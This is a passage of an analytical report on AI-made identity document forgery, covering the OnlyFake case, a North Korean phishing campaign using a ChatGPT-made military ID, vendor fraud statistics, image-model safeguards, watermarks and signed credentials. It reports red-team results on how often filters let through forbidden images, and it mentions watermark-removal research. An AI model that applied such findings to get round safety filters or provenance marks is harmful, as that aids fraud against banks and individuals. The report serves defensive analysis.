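An honest applicant who is falsely rejected can lose access to a bank account or a public service, or be investigated. Das and colleagues warn that false rejections may fall most heavily on people whose documents, scripts or countries are scarce in the training data. Standard error rates do not show this because they average over everyone.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 honest applicants hold a type of document that was rare in the detector's training data, and that the detector rejects 40% of them but only 2% of the others. It then rejects 200 people in the small group and 190 of the remaining 9,500. The overall BPCER is only 3.9%, but more than half of the rejected applicants come from a group that makes up 5% of the total.

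Public test data covers some regions much better than others. IDNet, for example, contains only American and European documents. Microblink's *FREUID Challenge* uses seven African and Asian document types with Latin and Arabic scripts, but this is still a small sample of the documents in use. Detectors trained on clean, sharp images may also work less well for people with older phones or worn cards.

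Human reviewers make similar mistakes about unusual cases. In the study by Ren and colleagues, reviewers suspected three files only because of features that were also in the genuine originals: a large transfer from a savings product, an empty account and amounts below one dollar. They could have suspected an honest applicant with unusual finances for the same reasons.

Das and colleagues recommend that services monitor error rates for different groups, have people review doubtful cases and give applicants a way to appeal. A fair appeal also requires a reason for the rejection. A single score for the whole image gives the reviewer almost nothing to check. If the detector instead flags the expiry date, the reviewer can examine that field or ask the issuing authority about it.

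## What criminals have used

Researchers made nearly all the forgeries in these detection tests. It is harder to find out what criminals use, because the evidence is scattered among court records, security firms' investigations, banks' reports and statistics from companies that sell identity checks. Criminals have certainly used generative AI to make false identity documents, but nobody has a reliable count of how often. The best-documented business of this kind grew mainly out of older techniques.

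### OnlyFake

Yuriy Nazarenko, a Ukrainian in his twenties, ran OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of false passports, driving licences and other documents. Cox, who interviewed him after his release from prison, reports that he began by editing scans by hand, which could take up to a week for a single good forgery. He then made reusable templates, and later built a website that automatically filled them with the details a customer wanted. He added generative AI last, once it was widely available.

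The AI generated faces and backgrounds to make the pictures look like real photographs, according to *Из квартиры дедушки в поле зрения ООН* ("From Grandfather's Apartment into the UN's Sights") (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report that draws on the interview.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced Nazarenko's guilty plea in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*. According to the announcement, OnlyFake offered driving licences for all fifty US states, US passports and Social Security cards, and passports for about 56 other countries. Customers could choose an image that looked like a scan or like a photograph of a document on a table. They could buy up to 1,000 documents at once, at a discount.

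Romania extradited Nazarenko, the creator of the OnlyFake website, to the United States in September 2025. In February 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud in connection with identification documents, which carries up to 15 years in prison, and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. In June a Manhattan judge sentenced him to the year he had already spent in jail, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*. Immigration authorities held him for another two months before deporting him.

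The published figures for sales and forfeited money are hard to reconcile. Prosecutors say that customers generated at least about 10,000 documents between 2021 and 2024. Cox gives the price as $15 each, a figure that does not appear in the announcement. At that price, 10,000 documents would bring in $150,000, but Nazarenko forfeited $1.2 million. Earning that much would take 80,000 sales, or more with bulk discounts. Customers may have generated far more than 10,000 documents, some documents may have cost more than $15, or the cryptocurrency that customers paid with may have gained value.

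There is less evidence about what buyers did with the documents. According to Antipov, a United Nations panel of experts wrote to OnlyFake in February 2024 that North Korean IT workers had used its passports and driving licences to get jobs under false names. The documents helped them register with freelance marketplaces, social networks and payment services. Nazarenko refused to give the panel the information it wanted.

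Some buyers were not criminals. FBI agents started making test purchases in May 2024. Earlier that year, Cox had used a document from the site to open an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, and former employees later told him that the exchange tightened its checks as a result. Cox's demonstration was more informative than most because a working identity check accepted the picture.

### How much of OnlyFake was AI?

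The interview largely supports Vinogradov's guess, published ten months earlier, that the site relied more on templates than on generative AI. Nazarenko already had templates and a way to fill them in automatically when he added AI. The automatic filling also explains the scale of the business, since ordinary code can put a thousand names into a template as easily as one.

Antipov reports that Nazarenko's competitors attacked the site and tried to steal the templates, which suggests that they valued them too. They would have had little reason to steal them if a general image model could have produced equally good documents at the time.

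AI still helped the forger, because a template cannot supply a new face for an invented person or a believable carpet under the card. But press coverage made AI sound more important than it was. Law360 calls the site "artificial intelligence-driven", while the prosecutors' announcement does not mention AI. In the newsletter *An AI Fraud Kingpin’s Confessions*, Cox (2026) puts "neural networks" in quotation marks when recalling the first exposé of the site, in 2024.

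Most of this history comes from Nazarenko, who had no obvious reason to understate the role of AI but gave no figures on its use. The prosecutors' account ends in 2024, before OpenAI released the image models that Xie and colleagues tested in 2025, and their successors. A forger who started today might rely on AI far more. Cox reports that OnlyFake inspired imitators and that the FBI shut down some of its competitors, but doesn't say how those sites made their documents.

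### A forged military card as bait

The clearest case of an AI-made identity document in a crime was an email attack, not an attempt to pass an identity check. In July 2025 the South Korean security company Genians detected an email whose sender posed as a defence institution and asked the recipient to review a draft design for a military employee's identity card. The link led to malicious software that could steal data and control the computer remotely. Genians' *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign* (2025) attributes the attack to a state-sponsored group, which press reports name as Kimsuky, a hacking unit that the US government has linked to North Korea.

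Genians found metadata in the image file showing that ChatGPT had generated it. A commercial detector also rated the picture as 98% likely to be a deepfake. The metadata is much better evidence than the score, because it names a source, and an attacker who wanted the card to look official had no reason to add it. Korea Daily's *North Korean hackers use AI-generated fake IDs to target South Koreans* says the hackers generated profile photographs and used them to make the card, but Genians, which examined the file, treats the whole image as ChatGPT's output.

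Genians reports that the picture reached the victim's computer only after the victim had opened the malicious file. The email had already persuaded the victim, so the card only had to look like the draft described in the email. A recipient who expects a draft will probably overlook a wrong typeface or a missing security feature. The case therefore shows that a state-backed group found an AI-made card worth using, but it provides almost no evidence about whether such a card could pass a check.

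It is also unclear how much damage the attack did. *North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to help forge deepfake ID* (Lee, 2025) reports that the targets included journalists, researchers and human rights activists who work on North Korea, but that the number of victims was unknown. Genians sells the kind of security software that its report recommends.

### Warnings and demonstrations

In November 2024 FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, issued an alert about fraud schemes that use deepfake media against financial institutions. It based the alert on suspicious activity reports, which banks must file when they suspect a crime. According to DWT's *FinCEN Warns of Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology to Circumvent Controls* (2024), a law firm's summary, the bureau had found a sharp rise in reports of suspected deepfakes. Many described criminals altering or inventing identity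 documents.

These reports come from real business, so they are more relevant than a laboratory test. But they record suspicions, and a bank employee who suspects a deepfake may be looking at ordinary editing. The alert also gives banks a reference term to put in such reports. In *FinCEN Warns Financial Institutions of Rising Threat of Deepfake Fraud*, Kennedy (2024) expects this to help the authorities track cases. However, the number of reports containing the term may not reflect the amount of document fraud, because banks are likely to report more after a warning even if fraud stays the same, and the alert also covers cloned voices and videos.

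The best-known public examples were demonstrations. In 2025, the year of Musielak's ChatGPT passport, social media users in India posted Aadhaar (national identity) and PAN (tax) cards that they had made with general image models. Posting such an image to alarm people about forgery is not fraud. The posts showed the risk of accepting a picture of a card at face value, but not that a bank would have accepted one.

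Journalists at Jiemian News and ThePaper themselves edited the identity documents they reported on in April 2026, so these were demonstrations too. Wu and colleagues note that the reports also discussed fabricated company notices, including a poster for a false executive appointment and a forged statement that a company was dissolving. This makes the reports easy to mistake for accounts of a crime.

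### What the industry counts

Companies that check documents see far more forgeries than courts or journalists do. The most detailed recent figures are in Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud*, published in November 2026, which covers the twelve months to the end of August. Entrust found a document fraud rate of 2.5%, presumably of the documents it checked, down from 3.1% a year earlier and the lowest in the eight years of the series.

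Entrust also distinguishes counterfeits, which are fakes made from scratch, from forgeries, which are genuine documents that someone has altered. Either can be a physical object or a digital image.

| Share of document fraud | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical counterfeit | 72.7% | 73.2% | 32.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |
| Physical forgery | 4.7% | 2.4% | 4.1% | 9.6% | 3.0% |
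| Digital counterfeit | 9.0% | 7.7% | 6.2% | 8.9% | 7.5% |
| Digital forgery | 13.6% | 16.7% | 57.5% | 34.8% | 28.4% |

The share of digital forgery peaked at 57%, the figure Wu and colleagues cite, and has since halved. Image models became much better at editing documents during those two years, so if AI editing had taken over document fraud, one would expect the share to have risen.

Entrust says that document fraud fell by 44% in two years, which puts the 2024 rate at about 4.5%. Converting each type's share of fraud into a rate shows that digital forgeries fell from roughly 257 to 71 per 10,000 checks, while physical counterfeits rose only slightly, from about 144 to 153. The share of physical counterfeits nearly doubled, mainly because there were fewer digital forgeries. Entrust reports "a 32.3% jump" in physical counterfeits, but it apparently misread its own chart, in which 32.3% is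 their share in 2024.

The other three categories, like digital forgery, do not separate AI from older methods. An AI-generated card might be classed as a digital counterfeit, or as a physical one if the criminal printed it. The two digital categories made up 35.9% of the fraud Entrust caught in 2026, so AI-made digital images can account for at most that share. The true share is presumably much lower, because people altered document images long before image models existed.

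Digital forgeries made up 47.2% of document fraud in Asia and the Pacific, 26.4% in Europe and 13.4% in the Americas. AI does not easily explain this difference, since criminals in all three regions can use image models. Entrust attributes it to more people in Asia and the Pacific opening accounts entirely by phone, where forgers have little reason to make a physical card. How a service collects documents may therefore matter more than which tools forgers have.

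### Fewer frauds, or better ones?

Entrust argues that the falling rate hides a more serious threat. It grades document fraud as easy, medium or hard, and medium fraud rose from about 2% of cases to 39% in one year. In its press release, Entrust (2026) leads with a twentyfold surge in sophisticated document fraud, but that figure compares shares of a shrinking total. Measured per check, the increase is closer to sixteenfold.

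That would still be an extraordinary change, because easy fraud had made up 97.8% of cases the year before. Forgers may have improved that quickly, perhaps with the help of AI, but Entrust may also have changed how it grades cases or what its software detects. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because Entrust describes the grades only in general terms, such as obvious signs of fraud for easy cases and a need for closer inspection for medium ones. A well-printed plastic counterfeit made without AI could also count as medium.

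In an announcement carried by the trade publication SecurityInformed, Entrust said digital forgeries made up 35% of document fraud in 2025, "up from a 29% average between 2022 and 2024". The average is correct, but the comparison obscures the fact that the share had just fallen from 57.5%. Entrust also said AI tools had made digital forgeries more sophisticated, but gave no figure for how many involved AI.

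Entrust can only count the fraud it catches, so its published rate would fall if forgers switched to images its software could not recognise, just as it would if they gave up. The detection tests make undetected forgery a serious possibility, although Entrust's commercial system may be much better than the public detectors.

### Whose customers?

Vendors' figures also depend on who buys their services. In Entrust's 2026 data, the document fraud rate was 5.7% in the Americas and 1.7% in Europe. A vendor with customers only in these two regions, and 35% of its checks in the Americas, would have an overall rate of 3.1%. If new European customers brought the American share down to 20%, the overall rate would fall to 2.5%, even if the rate in each region stayed the same. Entrust reported these same overall rates for 2025 and 2026. A modest change in its customers could therefore explain the fall,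 though the example does not show that it did.

The mix of targeted documents may change over time. Biometric Update's *Protect every layer of identity to thwart deepfake injection attacks* reports that Bangladesh's national identity card was the document fraudsters targeted most in Entrust's 2025 figures. A year later the Texas driving licence was first, and no Bangladeshi document was in the top ten. Criminals may have changed their targets, but it seems at least as likely that Entrust was checking different people's documents.

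Vendors' fraud figures for the same industry can differ widely. Entrust reports a fraud rate of 5.8% for cryptocurrency companies, while Shufti's *Identity Fraud Report 2026* (2026) reports identity fraud in 22.49% of cryptocurrency verifications in the first half of 2026. The two companies have different clients and may define fraud differently, so neither figure can represent the whole industry.

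Both companies sell identity checks. Entrust's products include document checks, face checks and software that examines the applicant's device, and its report advises organisations to use all of these. The advice may well be sound, but Entrust benefits if readers find fraud alarming. That makes its admission that the overall rate has fallen more credible, though it also presents the fall as evidence that spending on checks is worthwhile.

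### Stolen documents and false faces

Many identity frauds do not need a forged document. A forgery detector should accept a photograph of a stolen genuine passport, so the thief's main obstacle is the selfie check. A face deepfake targets that check by using AI to make the thief look like the passport holder.

North Korean IT workers have used both invented and stolen identities. OnlyFake could sell them documents for invented identities, but in another case the Justice Department describes workers whose pay was recorded under the names of real Americans whose identities had been stolen. Lee also mentions North Korean workers who used Anthropic's Claude to build false identities and pass coding tests, and accounts that OpenAI banned for producing fraudulent résumés. These misuses of AI for identity fraud did not require an AI-made identity document.

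*AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) reports that Socure, another seller of identity checks, suggests AI is drawing more ordinary consumers into fraud and that offenders exploit genuine identities to get past traditional checks. If so, AI could increase identity fraud without increasing the number of forged documents.

Statistics about deepfakes and injection attacks cannot be used as statistics about AI-made documents. Entrust reports that its deepfake detections rose by 165% in a year, to one every three minutes, and that injection attacks rose by 224%, but it counts both separately from document fraud. It also says that much of the injected material consists of genuine photographs, videos or documents used by people not entitled to them, though it does not give a figure.

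The growth figures also look smaller per check. Entrust says in the same report that the *rate* of injection attacks rose by 40%. If this figure and the 224% rise in the number of injection attacks describe the same attacks over the same period, the number of checks must have grown about 2.3 times (3.24 / 1.40). On that assumption, the 165% rise in deepfake detections is an increase of only about 15% per check.

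Account takeovers made up 52% of the bank fraud in Entrust's data. A criminal may use a forged document to recover someone else's account, but can also get in with a stolen password or a persuasive phone call.

### Why fraud is hard to attribute to AI

A bank that rejects a forgery has little reason to find out how the forger made it. If the printed birth date does not match the machine-readable zone, the application fails whether a person or an AI model changed the date. Courts also have little reason to find out. Nazarenko's offence was conspiring to commit fraud with identification documents, so prosecutors did not need to show that AI had made any part of them.

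Investigators who want to know how a forgery was made have few good kinds of evidence. Metadata identified ChatGPT in the Kimsuky case, but many files lose their metadata when someone copies, converts or uploads them. Confessions help, as in the OnlyFake case, but are rare. Without either, investigators have to rely on software that estimates whether an image came from an AI model, and its errors can badly distort a count of AI-made forgeries.

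Suppose a company catches 1,000 forgeries, of which 50 are AI-made. Its software recognises 80% of the AI-made ones but also attributes 10% of the others to AI. It would then label 135 forgeries as AI-made, 40 correctly and 95 wrongly. The company would report that AI made 13.5% of the forgeries it caught, when the true figure was 5%. With different error rates, the estimate could instead be too low.

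There is also no agreed meaning of "AI-made". An OnlyFake licence might have had a conventional template, details filled in by ordinary code, and a generated face. One company might count it as AI fraud because AI produced part of the picture, while another might not because no model had changed the text or layout. To say how much document fraud is due to AI, one would also need to know whether the buyer could have committed the same fraud without it, which neither count measures.

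Vendors could fairly easily make their figures more useful by reporting digital forgeries with confirmed AI content separately from suspected cases, saying what evidence they require, and giving results for the same group of customers each year. Outside examiners could also check a sample of the files, under strict access rules, to find out how often the labels were right.

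## Refusals, watermarks and other safeguards on image models

A company that runs an image model on its own servers can examine the request, the uploaded picture and the result before the customer sees anything. It can refuse to make a forged document, and it can mark every picture so that others can tell where it came from. A company that publishes its model for download gives up most of this control.

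### What the rules forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and illicit goods and services. They also forbid using people's likenesses without consent in ways that could confuse viewers about what is authentic. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also bans fraud and deceptive impersonation. Neither policy mentions identity documents by name, but anyone who makes a false licence to open a bank account breaks both.

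The main penalty is losing access. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, repeated violations can lead to restrictions on a person's whole Google account, not only the AI tools. That would worry someone who keeps years of email there, but not a criminal using a new account. Both companies let users appeal.

### Checks before and after generation

The first safeguard is the model's training. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for Nano Banana 2, lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning among its safety measures. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with suitable replies, which can include refusals. In reinforcement learning, people or other models score its replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely.

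A trained model can still misjudge a request, so companies add separate filters. Imagen, another Google image model, has filters that check the text prompt, any picture uploaded for editing and the generated images, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. The filters give each a harm category, such as violence or illicit drugs, and a confidence score.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar sequence. A language model first checks the request against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before it reaches the image model. A second model, trained to reason about intent, then checks the text and uploads, and later the finished image. If it finds a violation at either stage, the user gets no image.

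OpenAI also assesses the upload and the instruction together to look for malicious edits. This is particularly useful for identity documents, because a photograph of a driving licence and a request to change a date are each harmless alone but together may be an attempt at forgery. The summary of safeguards in OpenAI's April 2026 *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card lists checks on text, uploads and results but not this joint assessment.

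### How often the checks fail

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts written to produce forbidden images. The table gives some results for one of the model's two versions.

| Type of prompt | Harmless image | Request blocked | Forbidden image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violent and non-violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

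Forged documents presumably fall under wrongdoing, which had the highest failure rate of the nine categories, but OpenAI gives no separate figure for them. The percentages fit a set of 245 prompts, seven of which led to a forbidden image, compared with six (2.45%) for the previous version. A difference of one image is no reason to think that the filters got worse.

The failure rates are low partly because many prompts produced harmless pictures. Without those, 32 wrongdoing prompts remain, of which the safeguards blocked 25 and missed seven (22%). The same calculation for sexual content gives a miss rate of less than 1%. The difference makes sense because nudity is visible in the picture, while fraud depends on what someone does with it. The prompts were deliberately difficult and software graded the results, so none of these figures shows how often ordinary users get forbidden images.

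Google DeepMind reports that specialist teams tried to make its model break the rules, but the model card gives no failure rates. The card's examples of harmful content include hate speech and sexually explicit material, but not fraud or forged documents.

There is little outside evidence on how these safeguards handle identity documents. In the test of four AI assistants that Abrar describes, one neither refused nor warned the user, and another altered the card while warning about changes to government-issued documents. In June 2026 AI or Not, a detection vendor with a commercial interest in the matter, reported that 69 of 75 attempts to obtain identity documents from 16 image models had succeeded. There seems to be no larger independent study.

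One reason may be that OpenAI's rules prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who measures refusals without permission could lose access. OpenAI has reason to be wary of people who call themselves testers, but the rule leaves the public dependent on the company's own figures. Wu and colleagues recommend that developers publish confirmed cases of abuse and the types of request they tested, with the totals needed to calculate rates. They also recommend testing whole editing conversations as well as single prompts, and cheap versions of a model as well as the best one.

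### Props, specimens and research data

A film crew may need a passport for a character, a bank may need sample licences to train its clerks, and researchers need synthetic documents to test detectors. These images can look exactly like forgeries, and the image model's developer can see the request and the image but not how the image is later used.

Google reserves the right to make exceptions to its policy for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. It added this wording in December 2024, and Google's announcement, *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, also mentions journalistic uses. The exceptions are sensible, but a filter can't reliably detect whether a user works for a film studio.

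A filter could instead judge the design, allowing a passport from an imaginary country or a sample with a large specimen mark, but refusing a clean copy of an official design. Most film-makers could work within that rule. It would also permit a dataset like FantasyID, whose cards imitate no real document, but not one like IDNet, which needs official layouts. Some requests would remain difficult under any such rule, because a person who wants to straighten a photograph of their own licence, or cover its number before sending it to a landlord, is also asking the model to edit a real document.

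Providers could also decide what to allow based on who the customer is. OpenAI can grant named partners exceptions for uses it would otherwise prohibit, with written terms and safeguards. This would suit a government laboratory or a large verification company better than a student working alone. OpenAI's examples do not include document research.

The number of requests makes mistakes unavoidable. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If each image is one request and one request in 100,000 is for a forged document, there would be 40,000 requests for forgeries a week, and a filter that stopped 95% of them would miss 2,000. If the filter also blocked one in 1,000 harmless requests, it would turn away about 4 million a week. A stricter filter would miss fewer forgeries but block more harmless requests.

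### Monitoring accounts

Some misuse becomes obvious only over a series of requests. One request for a sample licence may be innocent, but fifty requests in an afternoon, each with a different name, probably aren't. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for signs of misuse, including fraud. Wu and colleagues report that xAI, which makes the Grok models, has introduced an identifier attached to individual requests to help trace abuse by software that uses its models.

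OpenAI also publishes reports on accounts it has caught. *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), a news summary of its February report, describes accounts that posed as law firms, real lawyers and US law enforcement to target fraud victims. Another group used ChatGPT to promote a fake dating service and probably defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month. These cases show that OpenAI can find organised fraud on its service, but they do not show how many documents were forged or how many accounts went undetected.

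Independent audits would provide better evidence. After Canada's privacy commissioner found that X Corp. and xAI had broken consent rules over sexualised deepfakes, both companies agreed to quarterly reports and annual outside audits. An auditor with similar access could measure how often a model produces forged documents without publishing the prompts.

### What a C2PA record proves

C2PA is a standard for signed metadata. When an image service makes a picture, it attaches a record of how the picture was made, for instance that an AI model generated it. It then calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the image data changes, and signs the record with a private key that only the service should have. In simplified form:

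signature = Sign(private key, hash(record + hash(image)))

A checking program recalculates the hashes and tests the signature with the matching public key. It also checks the certificate that identifies the key's owner. If someone has altered the picture since the service signed it, its hash will no longer match.

A valid record therefore shows who signed the file and what they stated about it, but not whether the picture's content is true. A camera that signs its photographs would also sign a photograph of a forged passport.

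If a supposed phone photo of a passport carries a valid record from an AI image service, a bank has strong evidence that the service generated or edited the picture. The applicant may still be honest and have used the service only to brighten a dark photo of a genuine passport. If the record doesn't list individual edits, the bank can't tell this from a changed birth date. It should ask for a new photo in either case, because the model may have redrawn parts that nobody meant to change.

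C2PA records are also easy to lose. OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images* warns that platforms, editing tools and file conversions can remove them, and a screenshot is a new file without the old record. An intact record helps only if someone looks for it. When GPT-4o's image generator was new, The Decoder noted that people needed a special tool to see its C2PA metadata. A verification service using these records should read them from the original upload, before its software resizes the picture.

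### What a SynthID watermark proves

SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, is part of the image itself. It should survive screenshots, resizing and compression, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*. OpenAI adopted it in May 2026, and pictures made with OpenAI's tools now carry both SynthID and C2PA metadata. Digital Watch Observatory's *Nano Banana 2 brings Flash speed to Gemini image generation* reports that Google also combines the two.

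SynthID uses trained neural networks, but a much simpler kind of watermark shows how an invisible signal can survive. A secret random pattern assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel. The program makes each pixel one level brighter or darker accordingly, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. To look for the mark, a detector calculates:

D = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / n

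Here w is the secret value for each pixel, x is the pixel's brightness relative to the image's average, and n is the number of pixels. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative terms almost cancel, so D is close to 0. Marking the picture adds 1 to each pixel's term, which brings D close to 1.

Suppose the picture has a million pixels whose brightness has a standard deviation of 20. Chance then gives D a standard deviation of 20/√1,000,000, or 0.02. If compression destroys nine-tenths of the watermark, D is still about 0.1, five standard deviations above zero. Fewer than one in a million unmarked pictures would score that high.

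A watermark usually carries less information than a C2PA record. It can show that a participating model produced the picture, but not which part was changed, such as the surname. OpenAI's public checker covers only pictures from OpenAI's own models, so a negative result does not rule out other companies' models.

Wu and colleagues mention that Google's watermark detector has already been useful outside identity checks, where it helped journalists expose a fake photograph of a hospitalised US senator. They also cite a security paper from August 2026 whose researchers removed watermarks from AI images. A watermark that survives a screenshot may therefore not survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

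### Why a missing mark proves so little

An image without an AI watermark or C2PA record may be a genuine photograph, the output of a model that adds neither, or an AI image that has lost its mark. Most genuine photographs of passports have neither, so a bank that required one would turn away most genuine customers.

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 document images, of which 100 are AI-made. Half of the AI-made images come from services that add watermarks, and the watermarks survive in 80% of those. The bank finds 40 watermarked images. The other 9,960 include 60 AI-made ones, so the chance that an image without a detected watermark is AI-made is about 0.6%, compared with 1% before the check. If forgers avoid services that add watermarks, the check changes the odds even less.

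A bank should therefore treat a mark as a good reason to investigate, but should not count the absence of one in an applicant's favor. To find unmarked forgeries, it still needs its other checks, including detectors that look for traces in the image, even though these detectors make errors.

### Models that people can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. No company reviews their prompts or can ban them. Whoever runs the model also controls the surrounding software, so its filters and watermarks may be turned off.

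Alibaba offers Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro as a hosted service, but lets people download the weights of Qwen-Image 2.1 under a research licence. Ideogram publishes the weights of its latest model under a licence that forbids commercial use. Wu and colleagues point out that users of open models are still bound by these licences and by laws against fraud, but the developer may never learn that someone has broken them.

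A developer can still make an open model less useful for forgery before releasing it, for example by removing identity documents from the training data. This is only a partial solution, because a model that can render text and edit photographs may be able to forge a passport without having been trained on many. The developer also can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, whereas OpenAI can change a filter on its servers for every user at once.

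Open weights let a bank or research group make synthetic documents on its own computers, without sending private samples to an outside company. They also make experiments easier to repeat, because a downloaded model does not change. It would be hard to block forgers without losing some of these benefits.

### What labelling laws require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has imposed binding transparency duties since 2 August 2026. Companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI output. The European Commission has published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025, and its rules cover services that distribute AI content as well as those that generate it.

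The law in the United States and Britain is less developed. Wu and colleagues mention the American Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, not documents. For Britain, they cite a parliamentary briefing on proposals for labelling.

These rules should make marks more common and checking for them more worthwhile. But a mark may still not reach a bank, and the bank may not look for it. Someone who uses a downloaded model to forge a passport is already committing a crime and is unlikely to comply with a labelling law.

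A label also doesn't make a false claim harmless. Chinese authorities detained a person for publishing a fake video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the post had an AI label. Similarly, a passport picture with an AI label can cause harm if the recipient misses the label and accepts the picture as proof of identity.

### Casual misuse and determined forgers

The best argument for these safeguards is that many potential forgers are not professionals. A teenager who wants to look older on a driving licence may give up after a refusal, and a tenant tempted to alter a document may hesitate when the company that runs the image model knows their name and payment details. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured how many people give up and how many try another tool.

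Safeguards can also help after a crime. In the Kimsuky attack, OpenAI's rules evidently did not stop the attackers from making the fake military card, but investigators used the file's metadata to identify the tool. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI responds to concerns*, OpenAI says it has internal systems for determining whether a video came from its tools. A company that hosts an image model may be able to connect a forged document to an account if it has similar systems for images and has kept its logs.

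One objection to safeguards on image models is that determined forgers will switch to open models, less careful services or ordinary image editors. OnlyFake relied mainly on templates, so stricter refusals by AI companies would probably not have stopped it.

This objection is a good reason for banks not to rely on the safeguards, but a much weaker reason for developers to drop them. Even a forger who has alternatives may lose time or get worse results. How much depends on how far hosted models outperform downloadable ones at producing documents, and the loss will shrink as downloadable models improve.

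## Verification that does not rely on how a document looks

A bank can avoid judging a picture by getting the same information in a form that a forger cannot edit unnoticed. The issuing authority can digitally sign the data on a document so that software can detect any change, or it can let the bank check the data against official records. A bank that still accepts photographs can at least control how applicants take them.

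### How a signature exposes a changed field

An issuer can sign identity data the way an image service signs a C2PA record. Its software uses the issuer's private key to sign a hash of the holder's data. The verifier later hashes the data it receives and uses the matching public key, which anyone may have, to check the signature against the new hash.

In RSA, a widely used signature method, the public key consists of two numbers, n and e, and the private key is a third number, d. The signature s for a hash h is:

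s = hᵈ mod n

Here "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The verifier calculates sᵉ mod n and accepts the data only if the result equals the hash.

A toy example uses n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, with the sum of the digits in the birth date as the hash. For 14/03/1992 the sum is 29, and 29⁷ mod 33 gives a signature of 17. The verifier calculates 17³ = 4,913, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 33, so the date passes. If a forger changes the year to 1982, the digits add up to 28 and the check fails. The forger would need the private key, d, to create a new signature for 28.

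This toy version is easy to beat. Factoring 33 into 3 × 11 reveals the private key, and many dates have the same digit sum. In practice, n has more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two records with the same hash under a good modern hash function. Many newer documents use elliptic curves instead of RSA, but the two keys do the same jobs. A large enough quantum computer could break both methods. NIST's *Updated Draft Guidelines* (2026), a bulletin about its work on mobile driving licences, announces new advice on that risk.

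The result of a signature check does not depend on how skilfully a document was edited, and unlike an image detector, the check has no threshold to set. But the verifier must be sure that the public key belongs to the issuer. For this, the verifier normally relies on a certificate, in which a higher authority signs the issuer's public key.

### Passport chips and signed QR codes

The chip in a passport holds copies of the machine-readable zone and the portrait, a hash of each group of data, and the issuing country's signature on the list of hashes. A reader recalculates the hashes, checks the signature, and traces the signing key back to a certificate from that country. The verification service can then compare the applicant's selfie with the signed portrait, so changing the printed portrait does not help a forger.

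Someone could still copy all the data, including the signature, to another chip. Many passports prevent this with a private key that never leaves the chip. The reader sends a random number, and only a chip with that key can give the right reply.

Das and colleagues warn that a relay attack can get around this defence by passing messages between the reader and a genuine chip somewhere else. They also consider chips unsuitable for many remote checks, because reading one takes special equipment. This is less of an obstacle now that many recent phones can read passport chips. Most countries now issue passports with chips, but many other identity documents, including ordinary American driving licences, have no chip that a bank could use in this way.

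A signed QR code is much cheaper, because it is only ink on paper. India's Aadhaar system covers more than a billion people, and its authority has offered such a code since 2018. The code contains the holder's name, birth date, gender, address and photograph, along with a digital signature that software can check without an internet connection.

A QR code has no secret key of its own, so anyone can copy a genuine one perfectly. The verifier therefore has to compare the applicant with the photograph inside the code, not the one printed beside it. The code gives no protection if a clerk only looks at the card, but proper scanning would expose the Aadhaar cards that people made with image models in 2025. The code on such a card would either lack a valid signature or show the details of the real person it belongs to.

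### Mobile licences and the EU wallet

A mobile driving licence is a signed record in a phone app, which is very different from a photograph of a licence. The state hashes each field separately, with a random number called a salt:

hashᵢ = H(saltᵢ, field nameᵢ, valueᵢ)

The issuer then signs both the list of hashes and the public key of the holder's phone. If a shop needs to know only that a customer is over 18, the phone sends that field and its salt, and the shop checks them against the signed list. The other fields are protected by their own salts. Without a salt on the birth date, the shop could hash all 36,500 or so dates in the past century and see which hash matched the one on the list.

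The phone also signs a fresh message for each transaction with its own private key, so a copy of the licence will not work on another phone. Rufrano, writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group that supports digital IDs, says these licences are useful to banks because they are signed, are presented from a particular device and let the holder share only selected fields.

The EU's digital identity wallet extends this idea to other records. *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that users will be able to store identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records, and that state registers will confirm their entitlements. Estonia's information system authority (RIA) explains in *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)* that every member state must offer at least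 one wallet within 24 months of 24 December 2024, when the first implementing rules took effect.

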